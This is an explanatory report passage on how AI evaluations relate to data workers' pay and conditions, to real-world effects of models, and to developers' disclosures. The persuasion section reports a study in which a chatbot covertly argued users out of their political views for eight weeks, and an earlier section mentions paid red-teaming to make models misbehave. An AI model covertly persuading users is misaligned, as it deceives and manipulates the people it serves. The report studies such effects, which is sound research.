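- **Grading tests.** Workers check the model's answers for accuracy, tone or safety.

Many data workers do more than one kind of job. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya, of whom 120 labelled data, 67 moderated content and 33 verified user preferences. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that workers on outside platforms rank and evaluate its models' outputs and attack the models to find weaknesses.

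The way companies pay for this work can distort an evaluation. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, quotes a former worker on Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. The worker said that people on one project had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if it didn't. This rule gives workers a reason to report doubtful successes. If the company also keeps only the completed tasks, its records will omit the failed attacks, and the model's failure rate calculated from those records will make it look easier to break than it is.

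### Do bad conditions lead to bad scores?

Readers cannot tell from a model's evaluation score what the data workers earned, how long they worked, what contracts they had, where they lived or whether the material harmed them. A worker who picks the better of two answers produces the same label whether she earns $2 an hour or $40, and two models trained on identical labels will behave alike.

An evaluation might still detect bad working conditions indirectly, if tired or underpaid workers make more labeling mistakes and the model learns from them.

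In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) randomly assigned different instructions and pay to 307 people, who labelled 100 photographs of building entrances as wheelchair accessible or not. People given precise rules got 85.6% right, compared with 74.9% for those given a vague standard. A £3 bonus for accuracy, on top of a £4.50 base payment, made much less difference. People offered it got 80.1% right, compared with 78.2% for the others. The experiment is good evidence that clear instructions matter, but the task took only about five minutes, so it provides little evidence about the effects of low wages or months of exhausting work.

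Other evidence suggests that how workers are paid matters as well as how much. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of research on labelling, reports that flat payments per item reward speed over accuracy and that long sessions without breaks make answers less consistent. In a survey for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk said higher pay made them try harder, though one warned that extremely high rates make people rush to do the tasks before others take them.

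Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest how strain on workers could affect a model without looking like carelessness. Suppose rested workers prefer a careful answer to a merely soothing one 60% of the time, but workers under strain do so only 40% of the time. If workers under strain make 70% of the judgements, the careful answer wins 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 46% of comparisons, and the reward model learns to favour the soothing one. Collecting more labels from the same workforce would only measure the 46% more precisely. This is a hypothesis, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from moderation and safety labelling, with less from ranking answers.

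Even if bad conditions often lower the quality of labels, nobody can infer the conditions from a model's score, because a developer can raise accuracy in other ways. If three people each label an image correctly 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 84% of the time (0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25). That is almost as accurate as one person with the precise rules in the experiment. In practice, vague instructions would cause people to make some of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller, but a developer could add more workers or discard bad labels.

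Data work can harm people without making a model less accurate. A moderator can label every violent image correctly and still have nightmares, and a worker can do excellent work for less than she needs to live on. A low score isn't proof of poor working conditions either, because the cause may be too little data or a poor training method. Anyone who wants to know about those conditions therefore has to study the workers.

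### What surveys and inspections have found

In 2023, *TIME* reported that OpenAI had outsourced the labelling of texts about violence, hate speech and sexual abuse to Kenyan workers who earned less than $2 an hour, as Laux and colleagues recount. The labels were used for a ChatGPT safety system. The report drew wide attention to data work, and researchers have since collected figures in several countries.

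For *Data Work in Egypt*, Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who do small online tasks, and roughly 600 to 700 people answered most questions. Fairwork, a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, examines individual companies using documents, interviews with workers and meetings with managers. It has assessed the East African operations of Sama, an outsourcing company (Fairwork, 2025), and a site in the Philippines run by Appen, a competitor (Fairwork, 2025).

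| Source | Who took part | Pay | Local comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | 134 workers in Kenya | Most often $200–300 a month | National average of $540 a month |
| Raymond and colleagues | Platform workers in Egypt | Average of $1.22 an hour | National average of $1.01 an hour |
| Fairwork, on Sama | 32 workers in Kenya and Uganda | At least $238 a month in Kenya | Above the minimum wage, below independent living-wage estimates |
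| Fairwork, on Appen | 129 survey responses and 14 interviews | About $278 a month | Above the minimum wage, living wage not demonstrated |
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity | 160 US workers, 15 of them also interviewed | Median of $15 an hour | 25% relied on public assistance |

The number of hours worked matters as much as the hourly rate. The Egyptian workers earned an average of only $58.76 a month from platforms, less than half the minimum wage of about $149, but they spent only 12.3 hours a week on them. At $1.22 an hour, a 40-hour week would bring in about $211 a month, so the hourly rate is not low by Egyptian standards. But the work is unreliable, and three-quarters of the respondents depended on it to pay their bills.

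Unpaid time also makes an hourly rate misleading. The US workers reported a median of 29 paid hours a week, or $435 at $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents were paid for time when no tasks were available. A worker with those 29 paid hours and three unpaid ones would earn $13.59 an hour, and one with eight unpaid hours would earn $11.76.

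Exposure to disturbing material is common in some of these samples. Sixty of the Kenyan workers saw graphic content daily and another 25 saw it every other day, and those with more exposure did not clearly earn more. In the US survey, 62% said their employer offered no mental health support. An Appen moderator said the harm "appears in dreams". Appen launched a wellness programme during the assessment, with counselling and ten extra days of paid leave, and gave moderators a tool to blur images. But management acknowledged that moderators have to remove the blur when they cannot judge an image otherwise.

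None of these surveys used a random sample. Wilson and colleagues recruited through a workers' collective, and the US survey spread through social media and workers' networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. The percentages are therefore poor estimates for the whole industry, but the responses are much better evidence that particular practices exist, especially when an employer confirms them. For example, Sama's workers reported that correcting tasks and attending compulsory meetings could be unpaid, and the company changed its overtime policy to pay for both.

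A point missing from one of Fairwork's scores out of ten means that Fairwork lacked enough evidence to award it, not that it found the company had broken the standard. Appen scored 4, and Sama's score fell from 5 in 2023 to 3 in 2025, although some conditions had improved. Fairwork had given credit for promises in 2023, but in 2025 it counted only existing policies and practices, and promises that had led to concrete improvements. It could not confirm seven of Sama's 24 earlier commitments.

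### Expert work and disputes over pay

Developers now also hire programmers, lawyers, bankers and scientists to write difficult problems and grade the answers. bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes this work as highly lucrative but unstable. One communications specialist enjoyed her rising earnings until the client cut the time allowed for each task, withheld pay for work that ran over and tripled the number of workers competing for tasks.

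Good information on expert pay is scarce. The newsletter AI for Social Impact reports that Mercor, a company that recruits such experts, pays more than 30,000 contractors over $2 million a day. That averages about $67 each a day, but it is nearly useless as a guide to rates because it doesn't account for how many of them worked that day or for how long.

Several US workers have sued over pay and over being classified as independent contractors, to whom companies owe fewer protections than employees, including on minimum wages and overtime. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers* (2025), one plaintiff alleged that a Scale AI subsidiary promised him $25 an hour and paid a fraction of that. Others said that disturbing content had left them with post-traumatic stress disorder. *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College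 Workers, Suit Says* (Morse, 2026) reports a newer case on behalf of thousands of students and others.

These are allegations, and the companies contest many of them. Scale AI told Gazetteer SF that feedback from its workers was overwhelmingly positive and that its teams worked hard to ensure fair pay (*Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit on the same day*). The US Department of Labor dropped an investigation of the company in May 2025, as the government was easing enforcement on contract work. Many workers value the flexibility. Some people in the US survey could not easily take a job outside the home because they had disabilities or cared for relatives, and many wanted to keep the work if pay and conditions improved.

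Monitoring is another source of conflict. On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed complaints against Scale AI in four European countries. The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance* reports that the complaints describe up to 19 trackers on Outlier, some recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. In the complaints, noyb also says that four workers requested copies of their data and received no answer.

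### What a useful disclosure would contain

The Foundation Model Transparency Index asks developers how they pay the people who produce their five largest sources of new human-made data, where those people are and what protections they have. The draft *Transparency Template* (2024) from Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies, also asks whether pay covers training and the time spent finding tasks, how many workers are employees or contractors, and what problems the developer found at its suppliers.

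Drawing on these questions, a developer could publish something like the following. The answers are invented.

| Subject | Example of a useful answer |
|---|---|
| Tasks | 300 people ranked health answers in English and Swahili, and 40 of them also labelled descriptions of self-harm |
| Countries | 260 in Kenya and 40 in the United States |
| Employers | One supplier employed 200, and its subcontractor hired 100 as independent contractors |
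| Pay | Lowest and median hourly pay in each country, counting waiting and training, next to a named living-wage estimate |
| Protections | At most two hours a day of disturbing material, paid counselling, and a right to change tasks without losing pay |
| Problems | 50 complaints about withheld pay, with 35 resolved in the worker's favour |

The living-wage estimate has to come with its method, because two companies could pay the same wage and disagree in good faith about whether it meets the standard. Sama says it follows an established method, but its calculation leaves dependants out of food costs. Appen's managers argued that a published living wage should apply to a whole family's income, while the organisation that calculates it recommended applying it to each earner.

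Small research teams have already published this kind of information. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), which proposes questions for documenting labelling work, includes an example in which workers received $6.25 for each batch of 40 tweets. The researchers designed each batch to take no more than 15 minutes, so that workers would earn at least $25 an hour, and checked how long the work took. Readers need those times to judge whether $6.25 was generous.

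Disclosing pay doesn't guarantee that it is good, but it lets readers criticise it. *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments, reports that annotators received the equivalent of $4.40 a day in India, $8.60 in Nigeria and $10.47 to $13.92 in Kenya, under institutional rates for consultants. Readers couldn't have checked a statement that only said all workers received fair pay.

Where data workers live also matters for judging the model. *Decoding Alignment* notes that the workers who ranked answers for an early Anthropic project all lived in the United States and that most had a university education. A pharmacy in Kenya might reasonably ask whether the people whose rankings trained its model had anything in common with its customers.

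### Subcontractors

Most developers do not employ these workers themselves. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva found at least 30 intermediary companies that supply data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Amazon appears to use 18 of them. Some intermediaries hire through other companies. GlobalLogic, which supplies workers for Google projects, uses at least seven staffing firms as well as its own employees, so people on the same project can have different pay and leave.

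The developer may therefore know what it paid a supplier but not how much the worker received. Workers can also be unsure which company they work for. More than half of the Kenyan respondents said they had worked directly for a major technology company, but some may have meant that they worked on its projects through a supplier.

A developer could require its suppliers to report wages and to require the same of their subcontractors. Companies already place other demands on suppliers. Silva reports that Amazon screens the data-work suppliers in its cloud marketplace for cybersecurity and for whether their staff sign confidentiality agreements. Silva found no sign that Amazon screens them for working conditions. Amazon replied that its general supply chain standards require all suppliers to maintain safe conditions and treat workers with respect.

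Developers have a legitimate reason to keep some details private, because a data supplier's projects can reveal a client's plans. When Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025, Google cut ties with Scale, reportedly to keep Meta from learning Google's priorities. But a developer could publish wages by country and type of work without naming any project.

Outsiders have far less information. *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) describes job listings that use a nickname for the client, and confidentiality agreements that stop workers from discussing their tasks. One project, called "Spoofy Doo", paid people in Egypt $50 to imitate security camera footage for an unknown buyer. Fairwork has assessed only four of the 30 intermediaries that Silva identified. Sama agreed to take part in Fairwork's assessment but did not let the researchers visit its sites or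 survey the whole workforce. Even a full inspection of a supplier would not reveal which models its workers had helped to train, because the supplier may serve many clients.

An inspection of the supplier can also miss the client's influence. US workers training a Google model through Appen won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour, and about a year later Google ended the contract, citing efficiency. *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) reports that Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies in April 2026 after Meta ended its work there. A supplier can promise workers longer contracts and better wages but may be unable to keep those promises if its largest client leaves. A labour disclosure should therefore also include how long the developer's contracts with its suppliers last and how much notice it gives before ending them.

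## How well do test results predict a model's effects on people and institutions?

Test results can help predict how a product will affect people, including those who never use it, but only if they are combined with knowledge of how people will use the product. A model's test results can even improve while its users end up worse off.

### What comes between a score and an effect

In the pharmacy's test, the model gave the right dose for 84% of the English questions, so a pharmacist checks every draft before it goes out. How many customers get a wrong dose then depends on how many bad drafts the pharmacist catches. Suppose the developer releases a model that gets 92% right. Mistakes become rare enough that the pharmacist starts to skim.

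| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a wrong dose | 16% | 8% |
| Share of these that the pharmacist catches | 95% | 80% |
| Customers who get a wrong dose | 0.8% | 1.6% |

The newer model makes half as many errors as the older one, but twice as many mistakes reach customers. The figures for the pharmacist are invented, and with a more careful pharmacist the newer model would be the safer choice. Testing the model doesn't show how careful the chain's pharmacists are.

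The pharmacy chain will probably adapt too. If drafts save time, a manager may ask one pharmacist to approve 300 a day instead of 100, which makes skimming more likely. The extra mistakes then harm customers, while the chain gets the savings.

Rare failures add up when a service has millions of users, as shown in the earlier arithmetic on safety tests. Errors also add up when many organisations rely on the same model. Suppose a good applicant applies to five companies, and each company's manager rejects 10% of good applicants. If the managers judge independently, the chance that all five reject her is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. If all five companies use the same screening model, and it makes the same decision every time, the chance is one in ten. An evaluation would give the same 10% error rate in both cases, but with the shared model, all five companies reject the same good applicants.

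### The same test result in two places

Suppose the chain also buys an AI tool that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. The tool has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of the people who have the damage, and 90% specificity, meaning it clears 90% of the people who don't. The chain offers the tool to everyone who walks into its shops, 1% of whom have the damage, and to patients at a diabetes clinic, 20% of whom do. The results for every 10,000 people in each place are as follows.

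| | Shops | Diabetes clinic |
|---|---|---|
| People with the damage | 100 | 2,000 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 1,800 |
| False alarms | 990 | 800 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 200 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 8% | 69% |

In general, if a share p of people have the condition, the share of alarms that are correct is

sensitivity × p / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

When few people are sick, even a low rate of false alarms among the many healthy people produces more false alarms than correct ones.

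In the shops, 11 out of 12 people flagged are healthy, and each needs an appointment with an eye doctor to find that out. If the local hospital has room for only half of the 1,080 people flagged and picks them at random, about 45 people with real damage will have to wait while healthy people are seen. Doctors who see mostly false alarms may also stop treating alarms as urgent.

At the diabetes clinic, an alarm is worth acting on, but a clear result is less reassuring than in the shops. About 2.7% of the people the tool clears at the clinic have the damage (200 of 7,400), compared with 0.1% in the shops. A patient who skips her yearly eye examination because the tool cleared her therefore takes a much bigger risk at the clinic.

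The tool is 90% accurate in both places, meaning that 90% of all its answers are right. In the shops, a tool that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate, even though it would find nobody.

### What evaluations covered in 2022, and what has changed

*Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined how researchers tested their models in 200 papers published between 2017 and 2021 at leading conferences on language and image processing. Of these, 195 evaluated a model. Accuracy was the most common type of measure, and 175 papers used test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Only 26 reported error bars. Few broke down results by group, and none included a fairness analysis.

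These habits suit a researcher comparing learning methods, but they suit a company deciding whether to use a model much less well. Hutchinson and colleagues identify six assumptions that someone has to make, to varying degrees, to treat accuracy as a measure of fitness for use. Each assumption would hide something about the eye tool.

| Assumption | What it could hide |
|---|---|
| Only the consequences of using the model matter | Whether patients agreed to the use of their photographs in training |
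| The surroundings can be left out | The waiting list at the hospital |
| The input stops mattering once the model has answered | Whether most mistakes are on older people's eyes |
| Benefits and harms fit on a single scale | Whether finding one case is worth eleven needless appointments |
| All mistakes are equally bad | The difference between a missed case and a false alarm |
| Test data resemble real use | Blurred photographs taken by busy shop staff |

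Testers now examine far more kinds of behaviour than in 2022, including cheating and resistance to attack. Some benchmarks, such as FrontierCode, also give serious mistakes more weight than minor ones. There has been less progress in examining the settings where models are used and how developers make them. Reuel and colleagues found in 2025 that developers' own reporting on bias and environmental impact was sparse and had declined, although outside researchers covered bias more thoroughly.

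Studies of effects are also still scarce. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) describes a Stanford University collection of 1,686 papers on AI in education. Only 52 tested how a particular use affected students or teachers, and just ten of those took place in US schools. This evidence doesn't repeat the 2022 count, but it suggests that evaluators have broadened the behaviour they test much faster than the effects they study.

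### Three trials of AI tutors

The leading AI models can do school mathematics easily, but that ability does not reliably make them effective tutors. Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 found a substantial gain, a small gain and a loss in student learning. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google, 2026) studied secondary schools in Sierra Leone, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied middle schools in Tennessee, and *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) studied undergraduates at the University of Maryland.

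All three give their results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely students' results are spread. A gain of 0.26 SD would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini | Khan Academy exercises with its AI tutor, Khanmigo | A study assistant built on GPT-4o |
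| Students | 1,763 in 12 schools | Students in remedial maths at 18 schools | 2,379 undergraduates with 30 instructors |
| Duration | Eight weeks of lessons | Two school years | One semester |
| Comparison group | Usual maths lessons | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | The same or similar courses without the assistant |
| Outcome | Maths test by an outside company | Standard maths test | Course grades |
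| Effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to +0.08 SD per school year | −0.37 SD within the same course, −0.29 SD overall |

In Sierra Leone, teachers decided how students would use Gemini. They planned each lesson, had students use the tool in pairs, and led a class discussion afterwards. Google had asked for 12 hours of use, and classes averaged about 15. Students mainly wanted a direct answer in only 5% of conversations. Google describes the intervention as "not a technological fix" and credits the teachers as much as the tool.

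The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from 0.03 to 0.49 SD, and Google was testing its own product. Students who started with stronger maths skills benefited more, with the effect rising by 0.195 SD for each standard deviation of initial skill. If the relationship is linear, a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 SD, while a student one standard deviation below gained about 0.06 SD. Google acknowledges that it wants weaker students to benefit more.

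Students in Tennessee could open Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, with one click while they practised, and it gave hints instead of answers. Nearly all the students tried it, but the median student sent it no messages on two-thirds of practice days and used it in 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The students' gains were about what earlier research on Khan Academy without the tutor would predict. Oreopoulos and Low cannot isolate the tutor's contribution, partly because many students in the comparison group also practised with software.

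In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder emphasises a different figure from the same trial, a gain of 0.14 SD. This is the implied effect of a full year of active participation, so a school that can keep students in the programme may reasonably use it. But it measures the combined effect of the exercises and the AI tutor, so it is not evidence that the tutor helped.

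The Maryland result is the hardest to interpret. About 74% of students' requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work, which might suggest that students got answers without learning. However, *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (Bartanen, 2026) points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant. At the end of the term, only two instructors had it set to guide students towards an answer.

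If the assistant had harmed only the students who used it, each would have had to lose about 2.5 SD to pull the class average down by 0.37 SD (0.37 / 0.15). A loss that large would move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%, which is not believable. Either the assistant affected students who never opened it, or something else explains much of the difference. The university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, suggests the first explanation in Maryland Today's *Study Suggests More Guidance Needed in Use of AI* (2026). She thinks offering the assistant may have signalled that AI was acceptable, so students turned to other AI tools.

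If she is right, the harm came from how students interpreted a decision by the university, and no test of the assistant could have revealed it. But the trial doesn't establish that explanation. With only 30 instructors, ordinary differences in teaching or marking could also have affected the grades, and the estimate for all courses isn't statistically significant by the usual standard. The −0.37 is therefore weaker evidence of harm than its size suggests.

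### Why the tutors' results differ

The three trials differed in tools, ages, countries and outcomes, so they alone cannot explain the gap between Sierra Leone and Maryland. Other experiments suggest that how people use AI could be part of the reason. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 SD, measured mostly with supervised pen-and-paper exams. University students can evidently benefit from AI when their instructors build it into a course.

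Oreopoulos and Low also describe an earlier experiment, by Bastani and colleagues, in which school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse in exams without it. A version that only guided students did not cause this harm. Both versions used the same model, so a benchmark score for GPT-4 could not have predicted the difference. The Stanford review found a similar but less consistent pattern. Students generally learned more when they used AI for explanations or practice than when they used it to complete their work, though neither use helped every time, according to Education Week.

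*StudentBench* (2026) tests for learning directly. It randomly assigns students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring, and measures how much they improve at material for the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate study. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains. This is much closer to what a school wants to know than whether a model can solve the problems itself. But researchers arrange the tutoring in such a study, so a good result shows how much a tutor can help students who use it, not whether students will use it, which was the difficulty in Tennessee.

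An AI assistant's effect on students also depends partly on what teachers do with the time and materials they gain. KIRO 7's *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* reports on a ten-week trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in a chain of private schools in Turkey. Teachers given an AI assistant mostly used it to produce lecture notes, assignments and exams, and their students became slightly less motivated. Average achievement did not change, but achievement fell among students whose teachers had been weaker before the trial.

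The lead researcher, Alp Sungu, suspects that stronger teachers revised the AI's drafts while weaker ones used them unchanged. Nobody observed the lessons, so this is a guess. A school that looked only at the average would have concluded that the assistant did not harm learning, and would have missed the losses among students who already had the weakest teaching.

### Open and hidden persuasion

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a study of persuasion by the UK's AI Security Institute, with nearly 20,000 conversations about policy. AI models moved people's views about five points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. If the effect were the same outside the study, a chatbot with millions of users could have an enormous influence on politics.

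Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up, for eight weeks
- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot, followed by one conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them

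Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points on the same question.

Everyone assigned to the open conversation was exposed to the argument. The covert chatbot could make it only if users raised the subject, and most people probably use chatbots for other things. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with open conversations likely overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a political argument.

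This is good evidence against predicting political effects directly from persuasion scores, but weaker evidence that the effects are harmless, because the experiment covered one policy and small shifts matter when many people use the same product. If 10 million voters used a chatbot that moved opinion by one percentage point, about 100,000 of them would change sides, which could decide a close referendum.

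Tadepalli argues that there is no evidence that AI persuasion has worked outside studies, even though every political campaign now has access to the technology. That is a reason to doubt large effects, but it does little to rule out small ones, because nobody could pick out a one-point shift among all the other influences on an election. Simon (2026) takes a similar position in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, accepting that AI can persuade people but arguing that real-world influence may be harder to achieve.

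### Programmers who thought they were faster

A 2025 METR study is one of the best-known examples of a mismatch between a model's test results and its effects. Coding models were improving rapidly on benchmarks, and METR wanted to know how much they helped experienced programmers in their normal work. It recruited 16 developers who contributed to large open-source projects, had them list 246 real tasks, and randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

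The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%, with a 95% range from about 2% to 39%. After finishing, they still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. So surveys of users are a poor substitute for measuring an effect, even when the users are experts judging their own work.

The trial tested early-2025 tools with people who knew their projects extremely well, so its result was not a good estimate for all programmers. It is also out of date. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and published its first results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. The margins of error for both estimates included no effect.

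METR thought these estimates were probably too low because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them unaided. If AI helped most with those tasks, the trial would miss the largest savings. Once a tool is useful enough to change how people work, researchers running a field trial may struggle to find anyone willing to work without it.

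### Why the hurricane forecasts carried over

Some tests predict usefulness well. Google DeepMind's hurricane model makes three-day forecasts that are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). The US National Hurricane Center ranks it among its best tools. Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that in the 2026 season up to 6 September, the model predicted storms' paths better than the center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days ahead. It predicted storms' strength about as well as the official forecasts did.

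Storm-forecasting models are usually tested by measuring the distance between a storm's predicted and actual positions, which is almost exactly what forecasters care about. Publishing a forecast doesn't change the storm's course, whereas students may stop doing exercises once they have an AI assistant. Each new storm also tests the model on an outcome that couldn't have been in its training data, and the result is known within days.

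Weather forecasters also have the skill to use a model's output. They compare it with other models and decide what to tell the public, so a bad forecast from one model doesn't have to lead to a bad warning. For a developer's test results to predict real-world effects this well, the test would need to match the job as closely, and most uses of a general-purpose chatbot are very different from weather forecasting.

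Even for hurricane forecasting models, test results only partly predict the effects on people. An extra day of reliable warning gives a coastal town more time to evacuate, but the number of lives it saves depends on whether officials act on the warning, whether residents believe it, and whether people without cars have a way to leave.

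## What do developers disclose besides test results, and whom does it serve?

Predicting a product's effects requires knowing how people use it, and developers hold most of that information. The pharmacy would like to know how many people already ask each of its three candidate models about medicines, and how often a bad answer has hurt someone. It will also need the developer's help if a customer asks how much energy the assistant used or who labelled its training data. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how much of this information developers publish, or asked people whether the published information is useful.

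### Thirteen companies and 100 indicators

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company one point for each of 100 pieces of information it makes public. Thirty-four concern the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use. For the latest edition, published in December 2025, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13 of them on their flagship models as of that May. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents, using an AI agent to help search.

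Two people independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then object or supply more information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. The final scores averaged about 41 points. IBM scored 95, while the image-generation company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI each scored 14.

| Information | Companies that published it, out of 13 |
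|---|---|
| Terms of use and a log of changes to the model | 13 |
| Results of capability evaluations | 12 |
| Measures against theft of the model | 8 |
| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Results of risk evaluations, at release | 4 |
| Evidence that the safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for rerunning the capability evaluations | 2 |
| Energy and water used in the final training run | 2 |
| Main sources of licensed data | 1 |
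| Overlap between training data and capability tests | 0 |
| Detailed figures on how much people use the model | 0 |

Almost every company published capability scores, but hardly any published what a reader needs to check them. None of the 13 companies disclosed enough for an engineer to tell whether a model owed a four-point lead to memorised answers. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI ran risk evaluations before release and reported the results at release, and only IBM published enough for an outsider to repeat them.

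Companies disclosed even less about what goes into a model and what follows from its use. On average they earned 15% of the available points for the properties of their training data, 26% for computing, 25% for usage data and 29% for impact. They earned 69% both for their rules on acceptable use and for information about the model's release.

The total score can hide as much as an average benchmark score does. Anthropic scored 46 points, which is above the average, but earned at most three of the 34 points for resources. A novelist looking for her books would learn much less from Anthropic's disclosures than the total suggests, while a customer who wants to know the rules of use would learn more. The Index also measures disclosure, not conduct. A company can earn some points by naming a supplier that has the information, such as the cloud provider that knows how much electricity the training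 used.

### Has disclosure declined?

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presented the 2025 drop as a fall in transparency, but the researchers had changed how they produced the scores.

The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index was the first edition to ask companies to submit reports. All 14 companies did, and they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. In 2025, only seven of the 13 companies submitted reports. Judging by the published scores, those seven averaged about 54 points and the other six about 25, so most of the drop in the overall average from 58 to 41 could come from including companies that did not take part.

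Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 are new, 36 are adapted from old ones and nine are the same. Some became stricter. A company could previously earn a point for describing what its model can do as vaguely as "text generation", but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company could therefore lose points without disclosing any less.

Still, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model, and the resulting carbon emissions, in 2024 but not in 2025. Stricter wording alone probably doesn't explain why Meta lost 29 points and Mistral 37 when Amazon lost only two. The number of companies willing to write a report also halved, which is a bad sign. The 17-point fall is a poor measure of how much more secretive the industry became, but there is no good evidence that it became more open. These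 scores predate August 2026, when the European Union could begin fining developers under its AI Act.

### Who reports on social impact?

Reuel and colleagues asked fewer questions about many more models. They collected 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored each source on the seven categories that Solaiman and colleagues proposed for base systems. A source got 0 if it did not cover a category, 1 for a vague mention such as "our model can exhibit bias", 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly.

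Developers averaged 0.77 across their release reports and later publications, and outsiders averaged 2.64.

| Category | Release reports with any information | Outside results found |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 33% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Uneven performance between groups | 35% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 41% | 154 |
| Privacy | 17% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 164 |
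| Data and moderation labour | 8% | 0 |

The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 comes partly from how Reuel and colleagues chose their sources. They found outside papers by searching for each topic, so a paper on bias was selected because it covered bias. They also kept only peer-reviewed papers, and reviewers usually insist on a description of the method. But they scored every release report in every category, giving a 0 whenever the developer had left the category out.

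Judging roughly from their published counts, more than half of the gap comes from developers leaving topics out, and the rest from thinner reporting on the topics they cover. Of about 1,500 scores for developers, 873 are zeros for categories that a release report did not cover. Without those zeros, the developers' average rises to about 1.8, and the gap shrinks from nearly 1.9 points to about 0.8. Peer review may explain some of the remaining gap.

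The zeros should not simply be discarded, though, because a reader who wants to know whether a model is biased learns nothing about that from a release report that doesn't mention bias. Release reports on their own scored even lower than 0.77, with those from companies averaging 0.56, and these scores fairly describe what their readers find. The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 is a much less fair measure of how carefully developers and outsiders work.

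Neither developers nor outside evaluators say much about data labour. Only 15 of the 186 release reports covered it, and Reuel and colleagues found no outside evaluations of it. Outside evaluators can fill the gap when developers don't report on bias, but they can't do so for data labour, which developers report on least.

Reuel and colleagues checked whether sources reported something and in how much detail, not whether the evaluations were any good.

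### Energy, water and emissions

Of the 13 companies in the Index, only IBM, Writer and Meta disclosed any of the main facts about the environmental impact of building their models. The 41% in Reuel and colleagues' data looks better mainly because they gave a point for technical details that can be used to estimate this impact, such as the type of chip and the running time. They also included many small developers and research groups.

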